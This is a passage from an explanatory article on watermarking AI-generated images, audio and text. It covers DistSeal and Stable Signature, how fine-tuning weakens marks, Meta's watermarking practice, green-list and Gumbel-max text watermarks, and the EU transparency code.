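where D₀ is the original decoder, D is the one in training and E is the extractor. The first term measures how far D's picture is from the marked example, and the second measures how many bits the extractor gets wrong.

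Stable Signature compares D(z) with D₀(z), the unmarked picture, so its two terms conflict: one rewards adding a mark and the other penalises any visible change. In DistSeal, both terms reward the mark, and the decoder has an example of a robust one. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the two losses using the same watermarker and decoder. After combined compression, cropping and darkening, the extractor read 91% of bits correctly with DistSeal's loss and at best 78% with Stable Signature's. This is a fair test of the loss, but the 78% is not comparable with the 92% that Stable Signature scored in 2023, because the generator, message length and edits were all different.

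The second place for the watermark is the generator, the network that produces the latents. The researchers mark the latents of the training images and continue training the generator on them, without an extractor. They tried this on a diffusion model and on an autoregressive model, which builds a picture token by token. Averaged over all the edits, the marked diffusion model scored 94.8%, against 96.8% for the marked decoder, and its pictures had a slightly better FID. For the autoregressive model, the extra training took about 50 GPU-hours, far more than Stable Signature's one minute but little compared with the compute needed to train a large generator.

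### How a marked generator forgets

Rebuffi and colleagues measured how much customising a watermarked generator weakens its watermark. They fine-tuned a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on only 50 unmarked images of one kind of subject, as a hobbyist might, using LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. After 2,500 updates at a low learning rate, bit accuracy was 82% for the diffusion model and 76% for the autoregressive one. At a higher learning rate, it fell to 70% and 65%.

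These figures sound better than they are, because guessing gives 50%. An accuracy of 70% means about 45 matching bits out of 64. If the bits of unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, the probability that such a picture matches at least as well is

[ C(64, 45) + C(64, 46) + … + C(64, 64) ] / 2^64 ≈ 0.00078

or about 1 in 1,300. The same calculation for all four results gives:

| Model and learning rate | Bit accuracy | Matches, out of 64 | Unmarked pictures that match as well |
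|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, low | 82% | 52 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Autoregressive, low | 76% | 49 | 1 in 82,000 |
| Diffusion, high | 70% | 45 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Autoregressive, high | 65% | 42 | 1 in 120 |

A platform needs 51 matches to keep false alarms below one in a million. Only the first result reaches that, and barely, so many individual pictures would fall short. The platform could lower its threshold to 45, but with a billion uploads a day it would wrongly flag about 780,000 pictures. It would still miss about half of the pictures from the diffusion model fine-tuned at the higher rate, since their average is 45.

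The faded mark is more useful when a platform has several pictures from one account, which Fernandez thinks detection should often use as evidence. If three pictures each match on 45 of 64 bits, the total is 135 of 192, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. This assumes that the extractor's errors on unmarked pictures are unrelated. If it tends to read certain bits the same way in every picture, those errors will add up too.

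### Choosing where to put the mark

Rebuffi and colleagues recommend watermarking the generator when an unmarked decoder is already public, and the decoder when the generator will change often. Stable Diffusion's original decoder is public and its users constantly fine-tune the generator, so a watermark in either part is at risk.

*Toward White-box Protection for Customized Stable Diffusion Models via Watermark LoRA* makes a more optimistic case for marking the generator. It proposes embedding the mark in the U-Net, the network that removes noise, because the U-Net holds the model's essential knowledge and disrupting the mark there would badly damage the pictures. DistSeal uses a different method, but its results are a reason for caution, since light fine-tuning of the kind people use to get better pictures of a subject weakened its mark.

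A developer might also mark both parts. Rebuffi and colleagues' tests of combined watermarks give a rough idea of how much one mark could weaken the other. Adding a post-hoc mark to pictures from the marked autoregressive model lowered the built-in mark's average bit accuracy by less than one percentage point. For the marked diffusion model, the loss was 7 to 8 points, and more than 20 after combined edits. Two marks would be harder for a user to remove, but the researchers acknowledge that removal remains possible, as with any watermark.

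Fine-tuning also weakens watermarks in the weights of language models. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that the detection rate fell to 37% after 1,500 updates, even at a 5% false-alarm rate, but *OpenStamp* (2026) reports better resistance than earlier methods.

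## What Meta has released, and why Llama's text carries no watermark

Eight weeks after announcing Stable Signature, Meta openly released SeamlessExpressive, a speech generator that came with a watermark, but the watermark was not in the generator's weights. SeamlessExpressive translates speech into another language while keeping the speaker's tone, pace and vocal style, so it could also help someone imitate a speaker.

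### Marks in Meta's open releases

According to Meta's *Seamless Communication*, all audio from its expressive models carries an inaudible watermark. The technical paper, *Seamless* (2023), describes a separate network that marks the finished speech, much as AudioSeal does. Because the watermark is post-hoc, a user who has downloaded the model can save the speech before the network marks it.

Meta's *Introducing a suite of AI language translation models that preserve expression* (2023) acknowledged a different weakness, that someone could fine-tune the watermarking network on its own until it no longer marked anything. Meta added that fine-tuning SeamlessExpressive for translation would leave the watermarking network untouched. This is an advantage over the music and image generators whose built-in marks faded when researchers fine-tuned them, but it only prevents accidental removal. Robin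 San Roman and Pierre Fernandez, both credited in Meta's announcement, soon wrote about deliberate removal. In 2024, San Roman and colleagues raised the familiar objection that users of open audio models can avoid post-hoc watermarks by deleting the code that adds them.

Meta may not have had a better option in November 2023. A mark in the audio decoder would have been easy to bypass. In 2024, San Roman and colleagues presented a method that marks the training data instead, which they describe as the first to put an audio watermark in the latents.

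The MusicGen weights that Meta originally released appear to contain no watermark either. San Roman and colleagues trained new models to produce marked versions, using 32 GPUs for the small size and 64 for the medium, and compared them with the original models as the unmarked baseline. AudioCraft, the code library that includes MusicGen, also contains AudioSeal, but Meta's *Module audiocraft.models.watermark* describes this component as a wrapper for training and evaluating AudioSeal, so its presence is not evidence that MusicGen's output carries a mark. A mark added this way would again be post-hoc.

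Neither release put Meta's argument for in-model watermarks into practice. Meta has, however, published research implementations of Stable Signature and DistSeal in Meta Seal, its permissively licensed collection of watermarking research. Other developers can use them to watermark their own generators, which is useful but a smaller step than releasing a popular Meta generator with the watermark already built in.

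### Services that Meta runs itself

Meta has gone much further with watermarks on its own servers, where users never get a copy of the model or the marking code. In November 2025, Meta described a system that marks videos on its platforms to identify AI-generated clips, establish who posted a video first, and trace the camera or software that made it. The watermarking network runs as a filter inside FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program.

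The engineers found problems that laboratory tests tend to miss. Their first version increased the data needed to stream a video at the same quality by about 20%, because compression software treats the hidden pattern as extra detail. They reduced the increase by choosing more carefully which frames to mark. Some videos also had visible flaws despite high scores on standard quality measures, so they recruited people to inspect the results and adjusted the settings accordingly. They had expected to need GPUs, but after tuning, ordinary processors took at most about 5% longer per video and were cheaper to run at scale.

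Meta's newest image generator, Muse Image, also uses a watermark. *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) announced on 7 July that pictures made in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai carry Content Seal, and that this watermark "stays intact" after cropping, compression, resizing or a screenshot. The Reuters test contradicts the claim about cropping. Meta also launched Muse Image in Instagram Stories and WhatsApp, but the sentence about Content Seal mentions only the app and the website.

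Meta told Engadget that this version of Content Seal is proprietary, although the company had earlier released open-source versions. In *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*, Engadget's reporter found that the public detector recognised new pictures and screenshots of them, but not pictures from Meta's earlier models. The reporter reached a daily limit after a handful of uploads. The limit, which the article treats as an oddity, may be a security measure, since attackers can learn from a detector's answers.

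Meta now relies mainly on hosted services, which avoid the problem that Stable Signature was meant to solve. According to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026), Meta was originally committed to open models but changed course after investing $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in 2025. Its current language model, Muse Spark, is available through the Meta AI app and an API, which lets developers send requests to Meta's servers without downloading the model. Meta therefore has less need of in-model watermarks for its own new products, though the technical case for them is no weaker.

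### What Llama's weights produce

Llama is a family of language models that Meta released with open weights, and copies remain on many computers outside Meta's control. A Llama model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" 40%, "floor" 25% and "sofa" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

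The weights only determine the probability of each possible next token. Whoever runs the model chooses the sampler, a separate piece of code that picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Stable Signature has no obvious counterpart for text, because a language model's weights include no final stage like the image decoder. The model outputs a list of probabilities, and the user's own code turns that list into words.

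### How a text watermark works

The usual place for a text watermark is the sampler. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom division of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division changes at every step, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. As *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) explains, the program then reweights the model's probabilities while it is generating. For a green token v, the new probability is

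p′(v) = p(v) e^δ / Z

where p(v) is the model's own probability, δ sets the strength of the mark, and Z rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. Red tokens get p(v) / Z. If green tokens start with half of the total probability, a δ of 0.62 raises their share to 65%.

To check a text, the detector reconstructs the green half at each position and counts how many tokens fall in it. It does not need the language model. Ordinary text should be about half green, and the z-score measures how far a text departs from that:

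z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens. If a text contains 130, then z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. If the tokens behave like coin tosses, about one in 70,000 unmarked texts of this length would contain at least 130 green tokens. To keep false alarms below one in a million, the threshold would have to be 134 green tokens.

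The watermark is weaker where the next token is almost certain, as it often is in computer code or a famous quotation, because a modest bias will not change that token. It is also hard to detect in short texts, which have too few tokens to count.

This reweighting happens in the sampler, not in the model's weights. A company running a chatbot can apply it to every answer, but someone who downloads Llama can avoid it by using an ordinary sampler. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes for the same reason that the methods companies use for closed language models do not apply to open ones.

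This technical reason is enough to explain why Llama's text carries no watermark, but it is an inference from how the models work, not a statement of Meta's motives. Meta was also under less public pressure to watermark text. The voluntary commitments that it and six other AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 called for watermarks or other provenance systems for audio and visual content, but not for text.

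### Meta's research on text

Meta's researchers have nevertheless worked on text watermarks since 2023. *Three Bricks*, a paper from that year by Fernandez and colleagues, dealt partly with the statistics of detection. If a text repeats a phrase, the same key values recur, and the detector can count the same evidence twice. To prevent this, the detector counts each combination of a token and its preceding words only once.

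*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a new model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the watermark. Meta reports that its researchers could detect this trace with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, designed a watermark for large commercial services. A green-list mark makes some words likelier than the model intended, which can lower the quality of the writing. TextSeal instead builds on a method called Gumbel-max, which leaves the probabilities alone and replaces only the randomness. The key and the preceding tokens assign each candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, and the sampler chooses the token with the largest value of

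R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "mat" has a probability of 0.7 and receives the number 0.5, while "floor" has a probability of 0.3 and receives 0.9. Then "mat" scores 0.37 and "floor" scores 0.70, so the sampler writes "floor". Averaged over all possible keys, "mat" still wins exactly 70% of the time. But the winning tokens tend to have high numbers, and a detector with the key can recompute the numbers and notice the pattern.

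With Gumbel-max, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys to restore variety. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, people noticed no difference in quality between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

The detector cannot identify which key produced a token, so it averages the scores from both. Averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise by less. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) solved this in *TextSeal2* by combining the keys into one and adding fresh randomness to keep the answers varied. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, TextSeal2 detected 91% of 200-token answers, compared with 81% for TextSeal. A company can also publish one of the keys, so that anyone can run a weaker test, and keep the other secret for full verification. This would partly solve the "judge and jury" problem that Fernandez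 raised about private extractors.

These tests used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They show that someone who runs an open model can choose whether to mark its text. In their survey of current use, Sander and colleagues report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mark their models' text, while Meta has "released" TextSeal, which does not necessarily mean that Meta uses it in a product.

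### Putting a text mark in the weights

For an open language model's text to carry a watermark, the model's weights must favour marked text under an ordinary sampler. The simplest approach is to change the output layer's bias, the numbers added to the tokens' scores just before the model calculates probabilities. But many open models have no such bias, as *OpenMarkX* points out, so a user could easily find and delete an added one.

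*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) introduced a less conspicuous method, watermark distillation, in which a "student" model learns to write like a "teacher" that uses a watermarking sampler. This worked for three kinds of text watermark, though the ones that distort text least required a lot of training data. The researchers also found that fine-tuning the student on ordinary text removed its watermark, unsurprisingly, since this trains the model to return to ordinary word choices.

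Watermark distillation also creates a risk of forgery. An attacker who trains a model on a company's marked text could then generate harmful text that seems to come from the company. The radioactivity that helps Meta detect unauthorised copying of its models could therefore also help a copier forge the models' watermark.

Gloaguen and colleagues argue that an open model's watermark must be durable, meaning it survives the changes users commonly make, including fine-tuning, quantisation and merging several models into one. They tested the existing methods and found none durable.

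Later watermarks survive more fine-tuning. After 300 fine-tuning updates, *OpenMarkX* still detected 70% of marked texts, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. After 1,500 updates, the rates were 37% and 23%. But these tests used a false positive rate of 5%, which is far too high for most purposes. If one in 100 texts on a website came from the marked model, a detector that caught 37% of them would be wrong in about 93% of the cases it flagged.

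*OpenStamp* reports tests on Llama-2-7B with a false positive rate of 1%. Detection remained high after the researchers rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits. They also fine-tuned the model on general web text, as an attacker might, and on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers used to turn language models into assistants. The paper cites an earlier finding that, after instruction training, a watermark can remain strong in general text but fade from the model's answers to instructions. Since people mostly use language models as assistants, a test on news or web text could make a watermark seem more durable than it is in practice.

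### What the EU code asks of open models

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the duty applies to AI systems rather than models, so it falls on a company that builds a chatbot on Llama. Another firm, William Fry, adds that open-source systems are not exempt. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, commits signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. It only "encourages" model developers to provide watermarking at the model level, and its definition includes marks introduced while the model is running, so a sampler such as TextSeal's would qualify. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft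 went further and suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, confirmed that Meta would sign but warned that too many different labels could overwhelm people. The European Commission (2026) listed Meta among the signatories of the providers' section in November. Meta has therefore committed to marking long answers from its own assistant in the EU, but not to putting a watermark in the weights of any language model it releases.
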